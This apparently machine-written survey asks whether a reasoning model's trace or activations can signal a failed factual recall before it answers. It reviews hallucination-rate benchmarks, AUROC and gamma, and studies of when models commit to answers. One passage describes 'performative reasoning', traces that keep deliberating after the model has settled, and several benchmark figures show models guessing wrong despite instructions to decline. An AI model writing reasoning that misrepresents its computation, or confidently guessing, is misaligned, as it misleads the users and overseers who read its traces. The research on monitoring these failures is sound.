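# Can a Language Model's Reasoning Trace Reveal a Failed Factual Recall Before It Answers?

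## The question and how an answer would be measured

Reasoning models are language models that write out a long working text before they answer, even when the question asks for a single fact. Suppose someone asks such a model what year a minor nineteenth-century botanist first described a certain moss. The model writes down 1843, then 1847, then that it is not sure of either. It then answers 1847 without mentioning any doubt. If 1847 is wrong, anyone who read the working text had some reason to expect the error. The question is whether, and how reliably, the text or the computation behind it can show before the model settles on an answer that it will get the fact wrong.

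The reasoning trace is the text a model writes between the question and its final answer. The model produces it one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and each new token depends on the question and everything written so far. The trace is therefore part of the process as well as a record of it, since a year mentioned early can affect what comes later. It records only a little of the model's computation, most of which happens in the activations, the numbers that pass through the network's layers as it processes each token. A warning that recall has failed could appear in the trace or in the activations.

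Factual recall means producing a fact from what the model learned in training, without search or documents. Training leaves its results in the parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how the network computes, and these contain no entry for the moss that an engineer could open and read. In document search, a program fetches pages and the model answers from them, so anyone can check afterwards whether a page came back and whether it contains the date. In recall, a stored date and an invented one look alike in the output.

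A model can fail to give a correct date because it never stored the date (an encoding failure) or because it stored the date but did not produce it this time (a recall failure). The final answer doesn't show which failure occurred. Recall failures are the more interesting target because the model had stored the date.

Whether a sign counts as a warning depends on when it appears relative to two points in the trace. Latent commitment is the point after which the answer the model would give no longer changes, whatever the text says. Researchers look for it by cutting traces short and forcing an answer. Stated commitment is the point at which the text first presents an answer as the model's own. "So it was 1847" is a stated commitment, but a list of 1843 and 1847 as possibilities is not. The two points can be far apart, since a model may be set to answer 1847 from its first token while the text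 still presents both years as possible. A model may also state 1843 and later retract it.

A sign of failed recall that appears only after stated commitment comes too late to withhold the answer. If it appears after latent commitment but before stated commitment, there is still time to withhold the answer, but recall has already failed. A sign must be readable before both to warn of a failure while recall could still succeed.

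This is easy to get wrong in an experiment. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, trained probes (small classifiers that read a property from a model's activations) to predict whether a 2.6-billion-parameter model would solve synthetic logic puzzles. An earlier version of the test read everything above the line reserved for the final answer, but 871 of 1,557 answers (56%) already stated the correct conclusion above that line. A probe reading such text may only be checking a stated answer. Kirin's later test therefore read only the first 48 tokens, and only in cases where a detector found no stated answer. This addresses stated commitment but not latent commitment. The activations at that point already encoded which option was correct, so the model may already have been committed to its answer.

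### How often models guess

Flat wrong answers like "1847" are common. The best current figures come from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of factual recall by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The model gets a question with a short, exact answer and has no documents or tools. It is instructed to answer only if it is confident, and told that declining is better than being wrong. A second model grades the result. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and an admission of uncertainty counts as no attempt.

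From these grades the firm computes what it calls the hallucination rate:

incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The measure excludes questions the model answered correctly. It is the share of the remaining questions on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining.

Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the question set in October, removing public questions and those that had become too easy. The set now has 3,000 questions, and Artificial Analysis asks each model every question once. In late October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported a rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2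 Sol. Newer models do not reliably guess less. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's rate on the old question set had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, but on the new set the rate rose from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra.

These percentages are shares of the questions each model misses, and each model misses a different number. Argon answers 48% of all questions correctly, so its 4% amounts to wrong answers on about 2% of the whole test. Artificial Analysis gives Opus 5.5 a net score of 48, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. Together with its 50% rate, that implies that Opus gets about 65% right and 17% wrong. Argon's net score is 46. The two models finish almost level because Opus guesses far more often but also gets many more questions right. Even Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model on the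 leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, gives wrong answers to more than half of the questions it misses. Its accuracy is 79% and its net score is 67, which leaves wrong answers on roughly 12% of all questions.

A model can have a low rate because it recognizes which of its answers are shaky or because it declines many questions, and the rate alone doesn't show which. A model that declined every question would score 0%. The rate also can't be used to distinguish recall failures from encoding failures. It does show that several leading models, even when instructed to decline if unsure, give wrong answers to half or more of the questions they don't answer correctly. If the traces or activations behind those wrong answers differ from the ones behind correct answers, a system could withhold the wrong answers and keep the rest.

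### AUROC and gamma

Testing that idea requires a measure of how well a sign separates wrong answers from right ones. The simplest sign is the number of hedges, which are words or phrases that mark doubt, such as "maybe" or "I am not sure". To score it, each trace that ends in a wrong answer is paired with each trace that ends in a right one, and the score is the fraction of pairs in which the wrong-answer trace has more hedges. Suppose two wrong-answer traces contain 5 and 2 hedges, and three right-answer traces contain 0, 1 and 3. The trace with 5 hedges has more than all three right-answer traces, and the trace with 2 has more than two of them. That makes five of the six pairs, so the score is 5/6, or about 0.83.

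That fraction is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the chance that a sign ranks a random wrong case as riskier than a random right one: 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. (Some researchers, Kirin among them, score right answers above wrong ones, which yields the same number.)

AUROC does not depend on how common errors are, which makes it convenient for comparing models but can also make it misleading. In the example, an alarm set at two hedges flags both wrong traces and one right trace in three. At the same rates, in a set of 300 answers of which only 15 are wrong, it would flag all 15 along with 95 of the 285 right answers. Only about one alarm in seven would then be correct, although the AUROC would be the same.

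Psychologists who study human memory usually report a different statistic, gamma. It takes the same pairs, subtracts the number in the wrong order from the number in the correct order, and divides by the total of the two. Here that is (5 − 1)/(5 + 1), or 0.67. Chance is 0 and perfect is 1. When no pairs tie, the two statistics hold the same information:

gamma = 2 × AUROC − 1

So a gamma of 0.5 from an experiment on people corresponds to an AUROC of 0.75 from an experiment on a model.

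Gamma can differ from 2 × AUROC − 1 when some pairs tie. If the last right trace had 2 hedges instead of 3, it would tie with one of the wrong traces. AUROC counts a tie as half a success, so it would be 5.5/6, or 0.92, and 2 × AUROC − 1 would be 0.83. Gamma leaves out ties, so it would be 1. In general, gamma equals (2 × AUROC − 1) divided by the share of pairs that do not tie.

The gap between gamma and AUROC can be very large. If a phrase appears in one of ten wrong traces and in none of ten right ones, 10 of the 100 pairs are in the correct order and 90 tie. Gamma is then 1, but AUROC is 0.55, barely above chance. Ties are common when most traces lack the phrase, or when people give ratings on a scale of only a few points. Unless the share of ties is known, a positive gamma from a human study sets only an upper limit on the matching AUROC.

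### Discrimination and calibration

AUROC and gamma measure discrimination, which is how well a sign ranks wrong answers apart from right ones. Calibration is a separate property of stated probabilities. When a calibrated model gives answers a 70% chance of being right, about 70% of them are right.

A model's confidence ratings can be calibrated without separating right answers from wrong ones, or the reverse. If 60 of 100 answers are right, a model that rates every answer 60% is calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its ratings are the same for right and wrong answers. A model that rates the 60 right answers 95% and the 40 wrong ones 90% has an AUROC of 1, but it is badly overconfident because its ratings average 93% and only 60% of its answers are right.

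Calibration matters when a system uses a model's confidence to decide whether to answer. The net score in AA-Omniscience adds a point for a correct answer, subtracts one for an incorrect answer and gives nothing for declining. Leaving partial answers aside, an attempt with probability *p* of being right is worth *p* − (1 − *p*) on average, which is positive only when *p* is above one half. A model that puts 90% on answers that are right 40% of the time will attempt questions it should decline. But poor calibration is easier to fix than poor discrimination. With enough past answers, an engineer can learn that "90%" from this model means 40% and move the threshold. No such adjustment helps a model that reports 60% confidence every time. Discrimination is therefore the first thing to look for in an early warning.

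### The difficulty confound

A signal can discriminate well between right and wrong answers just by tracking how hard the questions are. Suppose a model answers ten easy questions and ten hard ones, getting eight of the easy ones and two of the hard ones right. It hedges on every hard question and on no easy one. Of the 100 pairs of a wrong and a right answer, the model hedges only on the wrong answer in 64, only on the right answer in 4, and on both or neither in 32, so hedging has an AUROC of 0.80. But anyone could have made the same forecast from the list of questions without reading a trace. Within the hard questions, hedging doesn't separate the eight errors from the two successes.

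A sign in the reasoning trace can easily track how obscure a fact is rather than whether the model failed to recall it, since a question about an obscure moss, for example, is hard for everyone. Such a sign may still help a user decide which answers to look up, but it is poor evidence that the trace reveals a failed recall.

One check is to predict errors from the question alone, using things like its length, the obscurity of its subject or how often other models miss it, and then measure how much the sign adds to this difficulty baseline. Kirin's logic experiment shows how much the choice of baseline can change a result. On the first set of puzzles, the probe on activations from the first 48 tokens had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities the model had assigned to its own tokens. But prompt length and the number of steps in the proof alone reached 0.686. Kirin then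 ran 1,164 new puzzles with a fuller baseline that combined token probabilities with six facts about each question. The baseline scored 0.681, the activations 0.683, and the two together 0.734. Adding the activations improved on the baseline by only 0.053, with a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.109, which Kirin calls unresolved. The baseline was arguably a little too strong, since one of the six facts was which option was correct, and that isn't known for a new question.

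The other check compares a right and a wrong answer sampled for the same question, so the question's difficulty cannot explain any difference between them. In 73 such pairs from 43 of the new puzzles, Kirin's probe scored the right answer higher 74% of the time, against 52% for the baseline. The probe therefore picked up something besides difficulty, possibly haste, since the wrong answer came sooner in most pairs and a later check found the probe's advantage concentrated in those pairs. On school mathematics problems, the same comparison gave 53%, which is too close to chance to show whether the probe worked. Neither task is factual recall, so these results are relevant to the method but provide little evidence about how the moss question would turn out.

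Comparing answers to the same question can also help identify recall failures. If a model gives the right year in some samples and a wrong one in others, it has probably stored the fact and failed to recall it in the wrong samples. This isn't certain, because a model that has only narrowed the choice to 1843 and 1847 and picks at random will be right half the time. The comparison also leaves out every question the model always gets wrong, including any where it has stored the fact but never recalls it.

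## Why a model fails to recall a fact it has stored, and what reasoning changes

If a model gets the moss question wrong a hundred times in a row, asking it again won't show whether it ever stored the year, but asking in a different way might. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested a model on each fact in several forms, some of which make recall much easier than others. If the model gets the fact right in an easy form but wrong in a hard one, it has probably stored the fact and failed to recall it.

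### The completion test and the five profiles

The facts come from Wikipedia, a main source of training text. For example, three former members of the band Friends Again formed Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson. In the completion test, the model receives the Wikipedia passage up to the word "bassist" and has to continue it. A second test gives the same passage and then asks for the bassist's name. Both tests recreate the context in which the fact probably appeared during training, without including the answer. The model has to respond without a reasoning trace, so that it can't infer the name from other facts it has stored.

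Four more questions omit the passage. Two are direct and ask, in different words, which bassist formed Love and Money with the three musicians from Friends Again. The other two are reverse questions, which name Paterson and ask for the band.

The model answers every question eight times, and a second model grades the answers. Each question then gets a score that ignores partial answers and refusals:

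correct / (correct + incorrect)

Calderon and colleagues count a fact as encoded if the model scores above 0.5 on at least one of the two tests with the passage, and as known if it scores above 0.5 on all four questions without the passage. They ask everything with reasoning off and again with it on, but judge encoding only from the runs with reasoning off. The combinations make five profiles, and the table gives the share of facts in each for three of the thirteen models tested.

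| Profile | Encoded? | Answers all four questions? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Without reasoning | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with reasoning | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% |
| Recall failure | Yes | Not even with reasoning | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with reasoning | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
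| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% |

In the table, "recall failure" covers only facts that the model cannot recall even with reasoning on. The model also fails to recall the facts in the row above when it has to answer immediately.

The thirteen models gave about 4.5 million answers to questions about the 2,150 facts in the WikiProfile benchmark. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, among the strongest models at the time, had encoded 98% and 95% of the facts. Without reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 26% of all the facts despite having encoded them, and GPT-5 failed to recall 34%. With reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro recalled 58% of the encoded facts it had missed, and GPT-5 recalled 64%. Across all the models trained to reason, the range was 40–65%. Reasoning helped with fewer than 20% of the facts that the models had not encoded, which suggests that it mostly helps models recall stored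 facts and seldom produces lucky deductions.

Larger models store more facts, but they don't recall everything they store. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that the model failed to encode fell from 85% in the 1-billion-parameter model to 23% in the 27-billion-parameter model, while the share that it had encoded but could not recall even with reasoning rose from 13% to 32%.

### Where recall breaks down

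Recall is weaker for rare facts. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Without reasoning, it recalled 63% of the rare facts it had encoded and 85% of the popular ones. Reasoning raised recall by 20 percentage points for rare facts and 11 for popular ones. A wrong answer about an obscure topic may therefore be a recall failure more often than one would guess, at least if the topic has a Wikipedia page.

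Reverse questions also make recall harder. Without reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 83% of its encoded facts when the question ran in the same direction as the Wikipedia text and 74% when it ran the other way. When Calderon and colleagues offered four possible answers to choose from, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, and for nine of the thirteen models they were easier. The models could recognize a band from its bassist but often couldn't produce its name. This counts against a common reading of the effect, which earlier researchers called the reversal curse, that a model learns a fact in one direction only. With reasoning on, GPT-5's gap between direct and reverse questions shrank from nine points to two.

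Both patterns fit the idea that recall works best when a question resembles the text the model learned from. Wording alone seems to matter little, since none of 104 statistical comparisons between bookish and conversational versions of the same questions showed a significant difference. The direction of the question and the missing passage matter more.

When a model fails to recall a fact, it can often still produce the right answer, but with low probability. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. They rewarded correct answers, allowed no reasoning trace, and tested the models on facts that were not in the training questions. Accuracy rose by about 27% in relative terms. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, one model went from 30% to 46%.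 The untrained models could usually produce the same answers within 256 tries, so training had mostly turned unlikely answers into the most likely ones. Training did not improve accuracy on SimpleQA, a harder set on which the untrained models scored below 6%, perhaps because they had stored few of those answers.

### How far to trust "encoded"

The definitions make recall failures more likely to be counted. A model counts as having encoded a fact if it passes either of two tests, but it counts as knowing the fact only if it answers all four questions correctly. A model that always names the bassist but fails to name the band in one wording of the question therefore counts as failing to recall the fact. In the larger models, 40–50% of the failures were on reverse questions only. On direct questions alone, GPT-5 failed on about 17% of the facts it had encoded, half the headline figure of 34%.

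The passage might also help a model guess. Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable facts and repeated the analysis with other thresholds. Even when a model had to score above 0.99, the strongest models had encoded nearly all the facts, and more than 10% of facts were still available only with reasoning. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) reports that giving the model the first token of the correct answer fixed about 60% of the failures that reasoning could also fix, compared with 27–34% of the rest. Two different aids therefore tend to work on the same facts, as we would expect if the model has stored them.

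A more basic objection is that "stored" may not be a yes-or-no property. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, followed 230 simple facts, such as capitals and official languages, through the training of a 7-billion-parameter model. They tested each fact in six formats, including sentence completion, open questions and multiple choice. In 48% of the cases they could test, the model could produce a fact in one format but not in every other format it had mastered, which should not happen if it kept one copy of each fact. In other models they found small sets of parameters that mattered for one fact in one format. In one representative test, switching off such a set cut accuracy on that fact in that format by 29–89% and changed accuracy on the same fact in other formats by at most 8%.

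If that finding holds for larger models, a model might pass the completion test because it has learned to complete that sentence, but answer the question wrongly because it never learned the fact in a form it can use to answer questions. Whether this is a recall failure or a partial encoding failure then depends on how the terms are defined. The finding also offers one reason why reasoning helps, since a trace seems to let the model recall a fact using the parameters for more than one format. When Elhelo and colleagues switched off the parameters for the format they were testing, reasoning recovered most of the lost accuracy. When they switched off the parameters for other formats, accuracy fell more with reasoning than without it.

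WikiProfile also covers only facts that appear in Wikipedia, so we can't assume the 95–98% figure holds for the questions in AA-Omniscience or for everything a user might ask.

### What a trace adds to recall

Calderon and colleagues measured how often reasoning helps, but not what in the trace makes it help. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) investigated this with three models whose reasoning can be switched on and off: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. The models answered two sets of 1,000 questions. One set, SimpleQA-Verified, is a cleaned-up selection from SimpleQA, and about 90% of its questions need only a single fact. The other, EntityQuestions, asks for the author of a book, the maker of a product, a person's spouse or an artist's record label.

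They sampled up to 100 answers per question and computed pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* answers is correct. If *c* of *n* sampled answers are correct, then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With 2 correct answers in 100, pass@1 is 2% and pass@10 is about 19%. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. At large *k*, the measure shows which answers the model can reach at all.

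Reasoning raised pass@k for every model on both sets, and the advantage often grew with *k*. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, pass@k nearly doubled at some values of *k*. Questions labeled as needing several steps gained no more than simple ones, so breaking a problem into parts is unlikely to be the main reason for the improvement.

More varied guessing could also raise pass@k, because a model that names more years will hit the right one more often. Calderon and colleagues checked for this and found that, in models trained to reason, reasoning also raised the share of questions answered correctly almost every time, which scattered guessing would not do. In the Gemma 3 models, which were only instructed to think step by step, doing so made at least one correct answer more likely but consistently correct answers rarer, so guessing may explain much of their gain in pass@k.

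#### Extra computation

Each token a model writes gives it another pass through the network before it answers. To test whether this alone helps, Gekhman and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Flash write a trace, then replaced the trace with "Let me think." repeated to the same length before the model answered. Compared with answering without reasoning, accuracy rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. A single "Let me think." helped less, so the gain did not come only from switching the model into reasoning mode. They call this use of extra tokens a computational buffer.

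With its real traces, the model scored 27.9% and 56.9% on slightly smaller versions of the two sets. Meaningless filler therefore produced most of the improvement when the model answered once. Filler fell further behind real traces when the model had many attempts, and adding more filler did not close the gap. On SimpleQA-Verified, filler helped up to about 2,000 tokens and then became less useful. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) found a similar rise and decline with other kinds of filler and other tasks. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) points out that added tokens also change positions and attention patterns, so extra computation may not be the only cause of the improvement.

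Reasoning can help a model recall a fact without the trace showing any sign of it, which makes recall hard to detect from the text. When asked what year the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 2019 without reasoning and 2018, the correct year, with reasoning. The trace only restated the question and planned a web search that the model could not run. Filler text of the same length also led to 2018, while a single "Let me think." led to a wrong answer.

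#### Related facts

The content of a trace can help too. Traces on factual questions seldom contain step-by-step arguments, but they often mention facts related to the answer. Gekhman and colleagues had another model extract these facts, then removed any that repeated the question or gave away either the correct answer or the one the original model had chosen. They gave the remaining facts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, either as extra context with reasoning off or in place of its trace with reasoning on.

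Both versions clearly beat filler of the same length. On EntityQuestions, using the list in place of the trace worked as well as using the full trace, although the list was far shorter. When Gekhman and colleagues deleted every mention of the correct answer, the facts still beat filler, but by a smaller margin. They call the effect factual priming, after the idea in psychology that thinking of one concept makes related ones easier to retrieve.

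Their example question asks who was the tenth King of Nepal. Without reasoning, the model answered "Jitari Malla". With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and correctly gave Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev. The researchers then switched reasoning off and supplied the list without the tenth king, and the model again named Birendra. When they replaced the nine names with filler of the same length, it named the seventh king. The nine names work much like the passage in the completion test, since they rebuild a context in which the missing name is the natural continuation. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026), a study of words that models fail to produce, also compares its cues to the help that reasoning gives.

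### False facts as a warning sign

The facts a model primes itself with can be false. Gekhman and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash with web search to check the facts in 100 traces for each question. They excluded traces that contained no facts or contained facts that Gemini could not confirm or refute. When every fact in a trace was true, 41.4% of the final answers on SimpleQA-Verified were correct, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

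The AUROC of a yes-or-no sign like this depends on what share of traces it flags. Even at the most favorable share, these percentages would give an AUROC of only about 0.58 on SimpleQA-Verified and 0.69 on EntityQuestions. Counting the false facts, or considering their relevance to the answer, might give a higher AUROC.

Question difficulty also accounts for much of the difference. To reduce this confound, Gekhman and colleagues compared traces with and without a false fact for the same question. They used only questions that had at least ten traces of each kind and that the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. They plotted accuracy with a false fact against accuracy without one and fitted a line. A slope of 1 would suggest that false facts made no difference. The slopes were 0.84 on SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 on EntityQuestions.

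If the fitted lines start near zero, a model that gets a question right half the time with true facts in its trace gets it right about 42% or 43% of the time with a false one. Across all questions, traces with a false fact were right only 64% as often as clean ones on SimpleQA-Verified and 45% as often on EntityQuestions. Within a question, the figure is about 85%. Even this smaller gap may overstate the effect, because ten traces give only a rough estimate of a question's accuracy, and this noise flattens a fitted line. After accounting for difficulty, a false fact probably still goes with slightly lower accuracy.

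The verifier also needed web search, which is a practical obstacle because a system that can search for every supporting fact could usually search for the answer instead. Nothing in the trace itself marked the false facts as false. The verifier was told to call a fact incorrect if it found no evidence either way, so it could have mislabeled some true but obscure facts. Gekhman and colleagues checked 20 of its labels by hand and found them all accurate, but that is a small sample for an audit of this size.

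One part of the signal is whether a trace mentions any concrete fact, true or false, which a program could detect from the text alone, without search. In a simulation, Gekhman and colleagues selected only the traces that did so from the 100 for each question. Expected accuracy rose from 27.9% to 30.2% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 58.4% on EntityQuestions. Requiring all the facts to be true raised it further, to 31.3% and 59.8%. Question difficulty can't explain these gains, because the selection is always among traces for the same question. A trace that mentions no facts is therefore slightly more likely to lead to a wrong answer. The experiment did not test when the model became committed to its answer, so it doesn't show whether this sign appears early enough.

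Training could encourage models to write useful facts. *From Storage to Access* (Ying, Yang and colleagues, 2026) first rewarded models for writing linking facts that helped a separate copy of the model answer correctly, then for answering on their own. An 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 36% to 45% on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts. But the models also received some retrieved facts about each question, so they did not rely on recall alone.

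### Struggle that ends in recall

If related facts and extra tokens help a model find an answer, a trace full of wrong guesses may show that the model is still recalling the fact. Ma and Hewitt (2026) give an example in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*. They asked OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B in which country the Manuel M. Torres Dam is the largest hydroelectric plant. The model placed the dam in South Africa near the Vaal River, briefly questioned whether it was the largest in Africa, and answered South Africa. After Ma and Hewitt trained it further, the model suggested Mexico, then Venezuela, Vietnam and Colombia, with "Wait" and "maybe" along the way. It then recalled the dam's fuller name, the Grijalva River and the state of Chiapas, and correctly answered Mexico. An alarm that counted doubts and rival candidates would have rated this correct answer as riskier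 than the earlier wrong one.

Another of their examples had the opposite outcome. Asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the original model tried Rabindranath Tagore, then wrote "Abdul Hamid" several times, with "I think" and "Let's check" in between, and gave that name as its answer. The trained model simply wrote that the answer was Rudyard Kipling. In the hesitant trace about the dam, the model gathered new details, while in this one it mostly repeated a name. But two examples can't show that this difference is general.

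On average, traces are longer when recall fails. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the original model's traces averaged 41 tokens when it recalled the answer and 174 when it did not. On SimpleQA the averages were 78 and 126. These figures compare different questions, so they are confounded by difficulty. They also don't show that the model would do better by stopping sooner. When Ma and Hewitt forced three models to leave the trace empty, accuracy on TriviaQA and Natural Questions fell by 6.9 points on average. Calderon and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro could recall 15% of all facts only with reasoning, and GPT-5 22%. A system that withheld an answer at the first sign of failed recall would lose some of these facts.

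Ma and Hewitt's main finding is that models trained to reason about mathematics don't automatically reason well about what they remember. Adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised accuracy on factual questions by 0.8 points on average but gave no consistent benefit in mathematics. They then trained GPT-OSS-20B by reinforcement learning on TriviaQA, with a reward based on the final answer and its format. Accuracy rose from 60.1% to 70.0% on TriviaQA and from 30.7% to 34.9% on Natural Questions, but only from 3.5% to 4.1% on SimpleQA. Fine-tuning the model on its own successful traces raised TriviaQA accuracy less, to 63.8%.

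The trained model's traces were a little longer but did not look better reasoned, and the right answer often appeared sooner. Some of the gain may not depend on the trace, since Yang and colleagues improved recall in other models without one. The reward also did not depend on the trace's content, so training gave the model no incentive to write traces that showed readers whether recall was working.

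## When the model settles on an answer

Latent commitment is the point in a trace after which the model's answer no longer changes. The text doesn't mark this point, so researchers have to infer it. They can cut the trace short and force an answer, train a probe to predict the final answer from the model's activations, or have a second model predict it from the text so far.

### Forcing an answer early

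Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, split each trace into sentences. After each sentence they insert the marker that ends the model's reasoning, add the opening words of an answer and let the model complete it. They also do this before the first sentence, which gives the answer the model would produce with no reasoning at all. This is forced answering. Suppose a model writes six sentences about the moss, and a researcher forces an answer after each one:

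| Sentence | Text | Forced answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (nothing yet) | 1843 |
| 1 | The botanist was collecting in Scotland in the 1840s. | 1843 |
| 2 | The description might be from 1843. | 1843 |
| 3 | But the book on Scottish mosses came out in 1847. | 1847 |
| 4 | I am not sure of either year. | 1847 |
| 5 | So it was 1847. | 1847 |
| 6 | Let me check that again: 1847 fits the book. | 1847 |

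The forced answer last changes at sentence 3, so latent commitment occurs there. Stated commitment occurs at sentence 5. A system could still use the hedge in sentence 4 to withhold the answer, but the model has settled on 1847 by then.

Datta and colleagues record the last change as

t* = the largest i for which Aᵢ ≠ Aᵢ₊₁

where Aᵢ is the forced answer after sentence i, and t* is −1 if the answer never changes. Here t* is 2, because the answers after sentences 2 and 3 differ. If the last column read 1847 from top to bottom, t* would be −1. The model would have committed before it wrote a word, even though the text still weighs two years.

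Real sequences are noisier. The forced answer changed and then changed back within a few sentences about once or twice per trace on multiple-choice questions, and three to six times on mathematics problems. To remove these flips, Datta and colleagues accept a new answer only once it has lasted several sentences.

Forced answering can show when a model settled on an answer only after the trace is finished, because nobody can tell at sentence 3 whether the model will keep 1847. In *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026) measured how often a model abandons an answer that looks stable. They ran a 7-billion-parameter model three times on each of 500 mathematics problems and forced an answer every 64 tokens. In 736 of the 1,500 traces, the forced answer stayed the same for a while but the model later abandoned it, and 84% of those traces ended with the right answer. On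 one problem, the model gave 37 ten times in a row before it reached the correct answer, 46.

A forced answer can also be a placeholder that the model gives only because it has to answer. Mo and colleagues tested for this by asking for the answer in two wordings at the same point in the trace. A model that had settled on an answer should give it under either wording. The two wordings got different answers 54% of the time in the first tenth of a trace and 16% of the time in the final third. In mathematics, an early forced answer is therefore weak evidence that the model has settled, unless the model gives the same answer when the wording changes.

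Another limitation is that a single forced answer hides how close the runner-up was. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, instead compute the probability of each possible answer at every token. For a yes-or-no question they use

δ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

One study defines commitment as the first token where the eventual answer leads by at least 2 in log-odds (about 88% to 12%) and then keeps its lead until the text states it. The study tested a 4-billion-parameter model on simple arithmetic, such as whether a sum was even or which of two sums was larger. On average, the model committed 17 to 31 tokens before it stated the answer. It got 10 of the 64 comparisons wrong, and in 8 of those it had committed to the wrong answer early. Methods of this kind show which answer is coming but not whether it is right, and probes that predict correctness need different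 training.

### Three methods on the same traces

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared forced answering, a probe and a second model reading the text. It studied two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, on two sets of four-option questions. MMLU-Redux is a corrected set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and most of the questions need recall more than reasoning. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps to answer.

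They trained the probe to predict the model's final choice from activations in traces cut at random points. The probe weighs all the tokens so far instead of only the latest one. Averaged over all positions in a trace, it predicted DeepSeek-R1's eventual answer on MMLU 88% of the time, compared with 32% for a probe that read one token at a time. A probe trained on random labels got 28%, so the first probe was probably detecting an answer already present in the activations rather than computing one itself. They also gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the text of the trace so far and asked it which option the model was leaning toward, if any, with instructions not to solve the question.

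On MMLU, the probe and forced answering predicted the eventual answer with high accuracy from the start of the trace, well before Gemini could from the text. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started with much lower accuracy and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between how fast the probe and Gemini improved along the trace, where 0 means the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.42 on MMLU and 0.01 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.44 and 0.23, so the contrast between the benchmarks was less clear.

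They use the term performative reasoning for text that continues as if the question were open when the model is already confident of its answer. In their example, the question is what the term "New World Order" meant. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probe gave option B a probability of more than 90%. DeepSeek-R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times, while the probe's confidence did not change. Someone reading the trace would have thought the model was still trying to recall the answer.

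In another MMLU trace, the text and the probe's prediction changed together. The question asked what a line of code prints in Python 3. The probe initially favored the Python 2 answer, and its confidence rose to 90% as the model went through the options. Both changed at step 38, when the model distinguished between the two versions. So even 90% confidence from a probe of the activations does not prove that the model has committed to an answer.

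In 215 (41%) of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces on MMLU, the probe started at 90% or more and never fell below that. Changes of course, such as reconsidering an earlier step, were about half as common per step in these traces as in the others. The text therefore gives some indication of whether the model has settled on an answer, but a reader would need many traces to notice it.

The probe also predicted answers earlier in the traces of larger models. Its average accuracy on MMLU rose from 55% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output to 73% for a 32-billion-parameter one and 88% for DeepSeek-R1 itself. Boppana and colleagues suggest that larger models store more of the needed knowledge in their parameters and so depend less on the trace.

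These averages include both right and wrong answers, and a strong model gets most MMLU questions right, so they mainly describe successful recall. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) looks only at errors, in a 7-billion-parameter model that answers multiple-choice questions about images. In 33.8% of its errors, the wrong option was ahead by the midpoint of the trace and stayed ahead. By that measure, most errors were not settled until the second half. If failed recall followed the same pattern, there would be more time for a warning than the MMLU averages suggest, but questions about images test perception and reasoning as well as memory.

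### How often a trace changes the answer

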